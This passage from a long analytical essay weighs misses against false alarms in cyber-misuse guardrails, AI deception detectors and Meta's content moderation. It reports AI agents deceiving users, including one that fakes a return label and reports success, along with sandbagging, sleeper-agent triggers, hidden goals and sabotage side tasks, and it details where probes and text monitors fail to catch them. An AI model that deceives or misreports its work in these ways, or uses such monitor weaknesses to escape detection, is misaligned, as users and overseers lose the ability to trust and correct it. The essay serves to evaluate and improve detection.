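Defenders reply that refusals stop only the people who obey the rules. Bianco argues that attackers can pick GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which have far fewer restrictions, or remove the safety training from another open model. This reply is weaker the further those models lag behind the ones that refuse. As with a fallback to a weaker model, λ should include only the harm that the attacker could not have done with the next best tool.

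Defenders can switch to the same open models, however, so a smaller lag also reduces the harm from false alarms. Suppose that answering an attacker adds 1,000 units of harm beyond what an open model would allow, and that refusing a defender, who then has to work with the open model, does one unit of harm. If the lag shrinks to a tenth of its size, the figures become 100 and 0.1, and λ is still 1,000.

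The reply works only because switching is itself a burden, mainly for defenders. An attacker can take their time setting up an open model, while a defender may have to find hardware and get permission during a break-in. If this burden adds another 0.4 units for the defender, λ is 1,000/1.4, or about 714, with the larger lag and 100/0.5, or 200, with the smaller one. With no lag, λ would be zero, since refusals would protect nobody and defenders would still have to switch.

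Bianco asserts, without measuring it, that open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The claim looks plausible for reading logs and explaining known attacks, since GLM-5.2 did this for Hugging Face. Anthropic also found in its own tests that Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities behind Fable 5's withdrawal. The evidence is weaker for the hardest offensive work. OpenAI's specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could chain together, and nobody has shown that an open model can do the same. The defenders' reply is therefore a good argument for answering questions about malware, but a much weaker one for writing new exploits on request.

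Some attackers still use models with guardrails. Cisco Talos' *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy* describes prompt logs in which criminals got past those guardrails, so they evidently find these models worth the effort.

### One score, two groups of people

In Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that*, Bianco proposes that each organisation set its own guardrails. This resembles Jeffrey's view that the physician and the veterinarian should each decide how much evidence they need. But a provider has to find out who is asking before it offers this choice, because attackers would choose to have no guardrails.

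Suppose a filter gives a certain score to half of all malicious requesters and to 1% of legitimate ones. The table compares a million members of the public, one in 1,000 of them malicious, with a million vetted professionals, one in 100,000 of them malicious. Everyone makes one request, and in both groups a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

| | Public | Vetted group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requesters | 1,000 | 10 |
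| Malicious requesters with this score | 500 | 5 |
| Legitimate requesters with this score | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a requester with this score is malicious | 4.8% | 0.05% |
| Cost of refusing them all | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Cost of answering them all (λ = 200) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Better decision | Refuse | Answer |

The score and λ are the same in both columns, but the better decision differs because the threshold of about 0.5% lies between the two probabilities. A provider that filters vetted users more leniently may therefore care just as much about misuse as one that treats everyone alike.

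The provider should treat the two groups differently only when λ is between about 20 and 2,000. Below that range, it should answer everyone with this score, and above it, it should refuse them all. Access to a more dangerous model raises λ, so it should require stricter vetting.

The benefit would also disappear if thieves controlled one in 1,000 vetted accounts, because the vetted group would then be about as dangerous as the public. Much of what the verification programmes require makes sense as protection against such theft.

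### What applicants give and get

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak and has two tiers (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
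| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing experience |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also an in-depth review in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | General models with fewer cyber safeguards | Identity check; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
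| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | Specialised cyber models | Approval for this tier, and for some models a further approval |

Anthropic's tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, so an approved team can use Mythos instead of Fable with relaxed safeguards. Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Approval applies only to cybersecurity, which is reasonable because experience with malware doesn't show that someone should get help with biological viruses.

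Biologists have a separate route, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives verified organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research and development. An individual researcher without an eligible organisation cannot use it, whereas an independent security researcher can at least apply for Defense Access. Better measurements would help in deciding whom to admit. The benchmark *RefusalBench* (2026) compares 19 models' refusals across tiers of biological research prompts, as well as their overall refusal rates.

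The burdens are heaviest for small teams and in emergencies. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team Access applications within two weeks, although high demand is currently slowing Red Team decisions. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, so a company that applied after discovering a similar attack might be approved too late. Many victims hire outside specialists, who need a separate approval to use the programme for clients, and that takes about another week. Most members must also let Anthropic retain their data, which they may not want to do when the logs contain a victim's live passwords.

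Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals who apply to OpenAI's programme must pass a government ID check. The programme excludes anyone under 18 and isn't available in every region. A member who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may permanently lose the account. OpenAI's terms for organisations require customers to cover third-party claims that arise from using approved credentials against the rules, without the usual cap on liability. A large bank can probably accept that liability more easily than a volunteer who maintains open-source software.

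Vetting can itself produce false alarms, by turning away honest defenders, and misses, by admitting attackers. OpenAI's *Enterprise Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that the company's checks won't prevent all misuse. OpenAI has also had to withdraw access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and told those affected to apply again. Neither company publishes how many legitimate applicants it rejects or how many approved users turn out to be malicious, so the one in 100,000 in the worked example is an assumption that outsiders can't check.

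Approved applicants may also get less help than they expect, because a model can refuse a request even when no filter blocks it. OpenAI tested this with requests for advanced offensive work, such as chaining exploits and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the system-level filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

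The test left out the ordinary defensive work that Daybreak Blue is for, so the 2.0% doesn't show that the tier is useless. It does show that moving a filter's threshold has little effect on requests the model itself has learned to refuse. OpenAI had to train a different model for those requests, and a defender approved only for Daybreak Blue can't use it.

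## Deception detectors and the false-alarm rate they are allowed

A deception detector has to detect whether the model believes what it writes, which the text may not show, while the filters in the earlier sections only check what a request or an answer contains. An agent that reports "I deleted all the old emails" writes the same sentence whether or not it deleted them. A false alarm is a flag on an honest answer, and a miss is a deceptive answer that gets through. Researchers often allow a detector a false-alarm rate of 1% and report its recall at that point. But a 1% rate allows very different numbers of false alarms depending on whether it is measured over answers, an agent's turns or whole tasks.

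### How a probe turns activations into a score

Most of these detectors are probes, the small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. In the open-weight model Kimi K3, the list has 7,168 entries. A linear probe multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

s = w · h + b.

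If the list had only three entries, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had the weights (0.8, −0.4, 1) and the constant −1.5, the score would be 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts this to 0.73. A common design averages the scores of all the tokens in an answer and flags the answer if the average passes a threshold.

The weights come from labelled examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained the best-known probe of this kind in 2025. The model processes simple factual statements twice, once when instructed to pretend to be an honest person and once when instructed to pretend to be a deceptive one. Each statement breaks off early ("The blue whale is the..."), so the probe cannot separate the two versions by whether the fact is true.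 Logistic regression then finds the weights that best separate the two sets of activations.

### Two recall figures for one test

Apollo tested its probe on situations very different from the statements used to train it. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an inside tip and then has to tell its manager whether it did. In others, it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation or plays a character with a reason to lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports AUROCs from 0.96 to 0.999.

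Apollo set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers that had nothing to do with deception. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), Apollo reported recall of 96% or more at that threshold. The three researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in Apollo's code. After they corrected it, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

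The probe judges an answer by the average score of its tokens, so the threshold should be one that 1% of honest answers exceed. The code mistakenly pooled the tokens of all the answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceed. Suppose 98 honest answers have 100 low-scoring tokens each, and two short ones have five high-scoring tokens each. The high-scoring tokens are only 0.1% of the pool, so the threshold falls among the low scores and flags both short answers, which are 2% of all the answers. Whether or not short answers were the cause here, recall fell because the correct threshold was higher, so the original 96% came with a false-alarm rate above 1% of answers.

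Cooney and colleagues add that Apollo itself reports large swings in recall from small changes, such as reading a different layer. A single recall figure for this probe therefore deserves little weight, although its ability to rank deceptive answers above honest ones seems reliable on these tests.

### Thresholds that nobody would use

AUROC is the average recall over every false-alarm rate from 0% to 100%. Nobody would run a lie detector that flags 60% of honest answers, but AUROC gives recall at that rate as much weight as recall at any other. False-alarm rates below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total, so a probe that caught no lies at those rates and every lie at higher ones would have an AUROC of 0.99.

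A 2025 LessWrong post objected to the use of AUROC to evaluate Anthropic's probes for "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. Anthropic had reported AUROCs of roughly 0.97 to 0.99. The post borrowed its argument from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand is serious and one that does slightly better than guessing on everybody is not, even though the two can have the same AUROC. It asked alignment researchers to report recall at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. According to a reply, recall for Anthropic's main result was 25.6%, 89.5% and 96.8% at those rates. The probe still performs well at a 1% false-alarm rate, but at 0.1% it misses about three-quarters of its targets, which an AUROC of 0.99 does not reveal.

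The statistician David Hand had proved in 2009 that AUROC has a deeper problem. It amounts to an average cost, but the average uses different cost ratios for different detectors. To see why, take a calibrated detector and pick a test item at random. If its score is p, choose the cost ratio that makes p the right threshold, which is λ = (1 − p)/p. Scale the costs so that a false alarm costs p and a miss costs 1 − p, and work out the detector's expected cost at that threshold. Averaging over all the items gives

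average cost = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC),

where π is the share of deceptive items. The formula holds because of how the costs combine with the scores. Among items that score p, a share p is deceptive, so weighting false alarms by p amounts to placing the threshold at the score of a random deceptive item and counting the honest items above it. Weighting misses by 1 − p places the threshold at a random honest item and counts the deceptive ones below it. Both counts give the chance that an honest item outscores a deceptive one, which is 1 − AUROC.

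The cost ratios in this average come from the detector's own scores. The table shows two invented detectors, both calibrated, on 100 runs, half of them deceptive.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 50 runs at 0.08, 50 at 0.92 | 30 runs at 0, 40 at 0.5, 30 at 1 |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Cost ratios in the average | 11.5 and 1/11.5 | 1, and the extremes where only one error counts |
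| Mistakes when λ = 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Recall with at most 1% false alarms | 0% | 60% |

Detector A is much better for someone who minds both errors equally, but only detector B is useful to someone who can tolerate hardly any false alarms. Their AUROCs are equal because AUROC applies a different set of relative weights for missed lies and false alarms to each detector. The importance of a missed lie to a buyer shouldn't depend on which detector they are considering.

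Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied in 2011 that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that people always choose the best threshold for their costs. If they instead use a random item's score as the threshold, regardless of their costs, AUROC measures expected loss under the same distribution of costs for every detector. Defenders of AUROC can also point out that it is the chance of ranking a random pair correctly, which involves no costs. Both replies are right, but they don't help someone setting an alarm, who doesn't pick the threshold at random and has to act on individual runs rather than rank pairs. Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one fixed distribution of costs for all detectors. In its original form, that distribution is centred on equal costs, so it is also poorly suited to deception that is rare and serious.

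### One per cent of what?

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured how far recall can fall at a strict threshold. Nine models did everyday office and shopping tasks under pressures such as an official-looking notice or a broken file. In one task, the agent had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another wrote a fake one, emailed it, reported success and scored higher on task completion. A judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and labelled the report deceptive if it materially misled the user.

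Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to detect these labels. On runs by Google's Gemini models, the probe for outright false claims had an AUROC of 0.979:

| False-alarm rate, per neutral turn | Deceptive runs caught, of 37 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 | 100% |

With only 37 deceptive runs, the true recall could plausibly be between 10% and 34% in the first row and between 41% and 71% in the second. The ranges don't overlap, so the sharp drop is probably real. The probes read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed Gemini's transcripts, so they measured how strongly GLM represented the transcripts as deceptive, not what Gemini represented as true.

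The columns also use different units. Recall is measured per run, and runs average 16 turns, while the false-alarm rate is measured per turn. Every turn of an honest run is another chance for a false alarm. If the errors were independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn would flag 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%, of honest 50-turn runs. To flag only 1% of those runs, it would need a rate of about 0.02% per turn.

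Errors are rarely independent. A 1% false-alarm rate per turn could flag anywhere from 1% of 50-turn runs, if a few runs set off the alarm at every turn, to 50%, if no run sets it off twice. The AUROC in *AgentDecept* limits how many honest runs the detector could have flagged, assuming that Zhang and colleagues calculated it over whole runs, as the counts they report suggest. A ROC curve never falls, so a detector with 56.8% recall at a run-level false-alarm rate of x can have an AUROC of at most 1 − 0.432x. For an AUROC of 0.979, x is at most 4.9%. Independent errors at 2% per turn would have flagged about 28% of honest 16-turn runs. The false alarms must therefore have clustered in a few runs, or else the neutral turns used to set the threshold looked more suspicious to the detector than the turns in the test runs.

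The unit matters even more when deception is rare. Suppose an agent service handles a million 50-turn runs, and 100 of them (1 in 10,000) are deceptive. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate per turn, and errors that are independent across turns, would flag about 395,000 honest runs. Even if it caught all 100 deceptive runs, only about one in 3,950 flagged runs would be deceptive. The next table instead applies the sleeper-agent probe's rates to whole runs.

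| False-alarm rate, per run | Honest runs flagged | Deceptive runs caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 97 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 89 | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 26 | 2.5% |

Which row is best depends on λ. The strictest setting is best when a miss is between about 39 and 141 times as bad as a false alarm, and the loosest is best when a miss is more than about 5,400 times as bad. Between 141 and 5,400, the 1% setting is the best of the three, even though more than 99 of every 100 flags it raises are wrong.

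A probe with Apollo's corrected recall of 73.2% would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.0073% per run for half its flags to be right. Showing that a probe meets that rate would take around 41,000 honest runs with no false alarms, and *AgentDecept* had 295 runs with no false claim.

### Probes against monitors that read the text

A developer can also ask a language model to read an agent's transcript and rate how suspicious each step is. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) compared such monitors with probes in *Telling FIBS*. They trained the probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether they contain a statement the model should know is false. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena and BashArena, two sets of tasks in which some agents are also instructed to carry out a hidden side task the user did not ask for.

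After each step, the team appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and ran the probe twice, once with "Yes" filled in as the agent's answer and once with "No". Subtracting one score from the other gives the step's suspicion score and cancels whatever the context adds to both.

By AUROC, the probes and monitors are close. The best probe scored 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors. At a 1% false-alarm rate per step, they are far apart. With the model Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3. These are the results of several detectors for that agent on SHADE-Arena:

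| Detector | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance probe (how activations from six layers vary together) | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Axial probe (a small transformer over tokens and layers) | 50.3% | 66.8% | 86.3% |
| Small neural network on single tokens | 21.8% | 35.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B reading its own steps | 30.2% | 53.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 reading the steps | 0% | 0% | 62.6% |

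The AUROCs of the three probes differ by no more than 0.05, but at a 1% false-alarm rate the best probe catches more than three times as many sabotage steps as the worst. Someone comparing them only by AUROC might think the choice hardly mattered.

Opus 5.5 has a recall of zero largely because it refused, or Anthropic's safeguards blocked, 4.8% of the honest steps it was supposed to read. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted these steps as maximally suspicious, so no threshold could bring its false-alarm rate below 4.8%. Misuse filters hindered the monitoring of a sabotaging agent, much as they had hindered Hugging Face's investigation. The comparison is fair for developers who must buy monitoring through a public interface, but a company that can switch off the filters on its own model might get much better results.

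Text monitors still sometimes outperform probes. When the agent was Kimi K3, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged more sabotage steps at the 1% setting than any probe did. The probes' main advantage may be that they cost less to run, since they reuse activations the agent already computes.

The false-alarm rate is again measured per step. The SHADE-Arena runs by the three largest agents averaged about 34 steps, so a 1% false-alarm rate with independent errors would flag about 29% of honest runs of that length. But recall is also measured per step, and the detector is expected to flag every step after the sabotage begins, so the share of sabotage runs with at least one flag must be higher than the recall in the table. The team also chose the follow-up question to suit the test. On BashArena they asked about "a hidden side task", because the vaguer question caused false alarms in long runs. A deployer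 who doesn't know what kind of misbehaviour to ask about may have to accept more false alarms.

### Different lies, different probes

Natarajan and colleagues found that no single probe did well on every kind of deception. They trained linear probes on the model Gemma 2 9B with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and tested them on ten datasets. Probes trained with Apollo's default instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative raised that average by 0.032, and picking the best probe for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

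The larger gain is an upper limit, because the team chose each winner after seeing the test results. The differences between datasets are more informative. On a game where the model must convince the user of something false about itself, the default probe scored 0.984, leaving little room for improvement. On questions where the model is under pressure to deny facts it knows, the same probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means it usually rated lies as more honest than truths. A probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697 on the same questions.

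A second study, *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026), found an even wider spread. It tested probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, Kretschmar and colleagues' 2025 collection of lies by open-weight models. A basic linear probe, reading a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, had an AUROC of 0.84 on lies about the model's own identity and 0.13 on false denials of dangerous knowledge. At a threshold of 0.5, it caught 99% of the identity lies and essentially none of the denials. A probe trained on some of the denials had an AUROC of 0.95 on the rest, so the activations did contain the information, but the basic probe had learned the wrong pattern.

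High recall alone proves little in these results. The same type of probe, reading an earlier layer, caught 96% of lies about hazardous biology and computer security, but its AUROC was 0.64. Both numbers can fit on one ROC curve only if the false-alarm rate was at least a third.

One explanation is that a probe can learn something that merely accompanies honesty. *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out that when researchers train a probe only on situations where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same. The probe may have learned either one, and only situations that call for a lie can distinguish them.

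Lies that a model was trained to tell are also harder to catch than lies it was prompted to tell. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. Their version of Apollo's probe had a median AUROC of 0.91 on prompted lies but only 0.75 on these models. Its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, so recall was only about four points above the false-alarm rate. The probe still ranked lies somewhat above honest answers, but the threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for these models, much as it was for guard probes after a model update.

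The FIBS results are more encouraging. The axial probe was tested on eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five models, at least 0.81 for two more, and 0.63 for a model that deliberately does badly at maths. More varied training data and larger probes evidently help. But asking each model whether it had been truthful and comparing how strongly it leaned towards "yes" and "no" worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. The evidence so far supports matching probes to the lies a deployer most fears, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend, more than it supports giving up on broader probes.

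### Who decides that an answer was a lie

All these rates depend on labels, and deception is harder to label than harmful content because it requires judging what the model believed. Liars' Bench infers the belief from the model's behaviour elsewhere. In one part of the benchmark, a model first answers a multiple-choice question correctly in a neutral setting. It then gets the same question from someone who wants to build a weapon. If it picks a different answer, the benchmark labels that answer a lie.

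Part of the answer key appears to be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers for Llama 3.3 70B, and the checks contradicted the key for 13% of the samples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. If that 34% are not lies, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of about 66%.

A few errors among the honest labels are just as damaging at strict thresholds. If 1% of the answers labelled honest were really lies, a perfect detector would flag them and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1%. Nobody can measure recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on a dataset with that much noise. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the FIBS labels are wrong, which is unusually low for this field but still close to a 1% limit on false alarms.

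*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) raises deeper doubts that checking the answer key would not remove. The three Google DeepMind researchers focus mainly on strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false to get a result. They argue that several other things can look the same from outside.

- **A reflex.** A stick insect deceives birds without intending anything. A model that has learned to misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase, like Anthropic's sleeper agents, may also be reacting without any plan to mislead.
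- **A performance.** When a test cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret agent lying to the US president, it added stage directions about its ramrod posture. It was probably writing fiction, and an author who writes a liar's lines is not lying.
- **A changed belief.** After a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, the researchers found it very hard to make it say otherwise. It may have sincerely accepted the claim.

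How a test labels lies told in role-play determines which error it records. Apollo's role-playing test counts a flag on a deceptive character as a success, while Natarajan and colleagues describe flags on fiction and role-play as a known fault of the same kind of probe. The same reaction to made-up dialogue can raise a probe's recall on one dataset and its false-alarm rate on another. A developer has to decide whether to count a character's lies as deception before choosing a threshold.

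To make labels more reliable, some researchers call a run deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept this for current models but warn that it labels a run honest whenever the model deceives without stating the intention, so a detector that correctly flags the run is scored as raising a false alarm. The method also favours detectors that read the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues used written reasoning to check their models' beliefs, and a judge with access to that reasoning got a balanced accuracy of 0.82, which they attribute partly to the method of checking.

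FIBS avoids the question of intent and labels only false statements, mostly ones that contradict something earlier in the transcript, such as the output of a tool. *AgentDecept* compares reports with records of what happened. These labels are more reliable, but they leave out true statements that mislead, which matters if a capable model would choose to deceive that way.

### What each use can tolerate

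When a developer cites a detector's silence as evidence that a model is honest, misses matter most. Cooney and colleagues give the example of claiming that there is less than a 5% chance that a model believes it has some hidden goal. Silence multiplies the odds of deception by (1 − recall)/(1 − false-alarm rate). Suppose the chance was 20% beforehand. Silence from a detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate lowers it to 6.3%, which is still above 5%. Silence from one with 92% recall and a 20% false-alarm rate lowers it to 2.4%. The second detector would wrongly flag one honest model in five, and each of those would need further investigation, but a developer tests few models, so this extra work is manageable.

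The calculation assumes that recall on the test lies carries over to the lie in question. The probe that missed nearly all denials of dangerous knowledge would also have missed a model's denial of a hidden goal if the model had made it in the same way, and asking a hundred more questions would only have produced more misses. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, although they may still be useful as one auditing tool among several.

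People have to read what a live alarm flags, so their time limits how many false alarms it can raise. A team that can review about 1,000 of a million runs a day needs a false-alarm rate of around 0.1%, however harmful it considers a miss. At that rate, the sleeper-agent probe would catch 26 of the 100 deceptive runs. If each flagged run takes ten minutes to read, the team would spend about 6.7 hours per deceptive run found, compared with 19 hours at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A second automatic check, like the one that follows Anthropic's weapons probe, would make the same review time go further.

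Reviewers can't settle every flag, however. They can check a claim about deleted emails against the log, but they can't do the same for a model's denial that it has a hidden goal, because an honest model would write the same words. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested this case with two models that gave identical denials, one true and one false. Their probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, but a reviewer with only the transcript couldn't have told whether a particular flag was right.

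Smith and colleagues also mention using detectors in training, where a flagged answer would earn a lower reward. Each false alarm would teach the model to avoid something honest, and each miss would leave a lie unpunished. Training might average out random false alarms, but probes that react to fiction make the same mistake repeatedly, so the model would learn to write less fiction.

The right threshold also changes as training makes lies rarer. If 10% of 10,000 training answers are lies, a detector with 73.2% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate penalises 732 lies and 90 honest answers, so 11% of the penalties are wrong. If the developer keeps the same threshold after lies have fallen to 0.1% of answers, the detector penalises about seven lies and 100 honest answers per 10,000, so 93% of the penalties are wrong.

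## Moderation on social platforms after Meta's 2025 change

Social platforms were trading misses against false alarms long before chatbots existed, usually without saying which error they preferred to make. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made its preference public on 7 January 2025, when it announced that its automated systems were removing too many harmless posts and that it would change them. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, called this a trade-off and warned users that "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

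Before the 2025 change, Meta's systems scanned for every kind of violation. Under the new policy, they would search mainly for illegal and severe ones, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta would usually wait until a user reported a post. It would also require much more confidence before removing anything. Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, when it was removing millions of items a day. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the estimate excluded action against large-scale spam.

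Requiring more confidence raises the threshold, which gives misses less weight than before. Waiting for a report changes the base rate instead. Suppose 0.1% of all posts are bullying, but 10% of reported posts are. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate would have a precision of about 8% on all posts and 91% on reported ones. But bullying that nobody reports would stay up.

That drawback is greater where Meta acts on a post only if the target personally reports it, as with some milder bullying. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up and funds to review its decisions, recommended letting people name friends who could report on their behalf. Meta replied in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case page it updated in 2025, that it would look into the idea but considered it technically difficult and open to abuse. Meta kept a stricter setting for teenagers and still hides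 bullying from them before anyone reports it.

### Fewer mistakes and more violent content

Meta has published enforcement figures several times since the change. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026) introduced the latest figures, which run to the end of June 2026. Prevalence in the table is the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

| Period | Mistaken removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content, Facebook | Prevalence of bullying, Facebook |
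|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | 0.06–0.07% |
| January–March 2025 | US mistakes halved | about 0.09% | 0.07–0.08% |
| April–June 2025 | US mistakes down over 75% | up | no notable change |
| July–September 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% | up |
| October–December 2025 | steady, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16% | no notable change |
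| April–June 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | no notable change |

Particle.news' *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase* reports that total removals fell from nearly 2.4 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to about 1.6 billion in the next. The drop alone is little evidence of how either error changed, because removals fall when a platform makes fewer false alarms, when it misses more violations, and when people post less rule-breaking content.

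The fall in mistakes is also ambiguous. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment is no better. According to Particle.news, Meta reported that weekly mistakes had fallen by more than 90% worldwide by the third quarter of 2025. Suppose Meta had been removing 100 items, 15 of them by mistake, the midpoint of its own estimate. A 90% fall leaves 1.5 mistakes. If those are a tenth of all removals, Meta now removes 15 items, and its correct removals have dropped from 85 to 13.5. If it had started with 10 or 20 mistakes instead of 15, correct removals would have dropped by between 77% and 90%.

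The weekly count and the share of removals may cover different kinds of enforcement, and total removals fell by only a third in the first quarter, so it would be rash to conclude that Meta stopped catching four-fifths of what it used to catch. But the first two figures also don't support the conclusion that Meta stopped making mistakes and still caught as much as before.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that about one removal in ten was wrong, and that less than 0.1% of everything people posted was wrongly removed. The first figure is one minus precision, and the second is close to the false-alarm rate because nearly everything people post is harmless. Particle.news gives the underlying counts as more than 36.5 million false alarms on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or roughly 570,000 a day combined.

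The best public evidence on misses is prevalence, the share of views that are of violating content. Meta estimates it by drawing a random sample of views and having the content labelled, so the estimate doesn't depend on user complaints. Prevalence differs from a miss rate because it leaves out whatever Meta removed before people saw it. Violent content on Facebook roughly tripled as a share of views between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2025. That would happen if Meta went from preventing 90% of such views to preventing 70%, because the share getting through would rise from 10% to 30%. It would also happen if Meta's performance stayed the same and people posted three times as much violent content.

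Meta's explanations point to both causes at different times. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's rise to "changes we made to reduce mistakes", a clear admission of the trade-off. Meta attributed the third-quarter rise largely to better training for the reviewers who label the samples, and the fall at the end of the year to adjustments in its automatic detection. For the rise in 2026, its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) cites real-world events.

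The bullying figures are harder to use. The bullying page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* explains that prevalence counts only cases that are clear without context, and much bullying depends on who is talking to whom. Meta also loosened some of its rules in January 2025. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, objects that a post the new rules allow is no longer a violation, so it can't raise the measured prevalence however much it hurts someone.

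Another change could affect every later comparison. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence from the next report on. If the models that label the samples tend to miss the same violations as the models that remove posts, some violating posts will stay on the platform and not be counted in the prevalence estimates.

Meta has also been replacing its human reviewers. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that by June 2026 language models handled about half of review requests. In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and caught 10% more violations. If "mistakes" means false alarms, both kinds of error fell, which would mean the detector itself improved. But *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) relays employees' complaints to the Guardian that the systems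 miss nuance and remove posts they shouldn't. Both accounts could be right, since the models could do better than people on average and still handle difficult cases badly.

### The Oversight Board and outside researchers

In April 2025, the Oversight Board responded to the change when it decided 11 cases together. Its *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* criticised Meta for announcing the new rules "hastily" and for publishing nothing about any prior assessment of their effect on human rights. The Board asked Meta to examine whether less automated detection would have uneven consequences, especially in countries at war or in crisis. It also asked for regular public updates on the effects on LGBTQIA+ people. Meta replied that it had assessed the risks beforehand, and committed only to "assess the feasibility" of the updates.

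The 11 cases included both kinds of error. Meta had removed a drag artist's video for a slur that the artist used about themselves, which its rules allow. It had left up a comment that dehumanised people with Down syndrome, and three posts that called for violence during the 2024 riots in Britain. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board found that Meta had also missed a deepfake of a British local politician that contained hate speech against refugees. The Board picks cases because they are difficult or important, so its cases show how errors happen but not how often.

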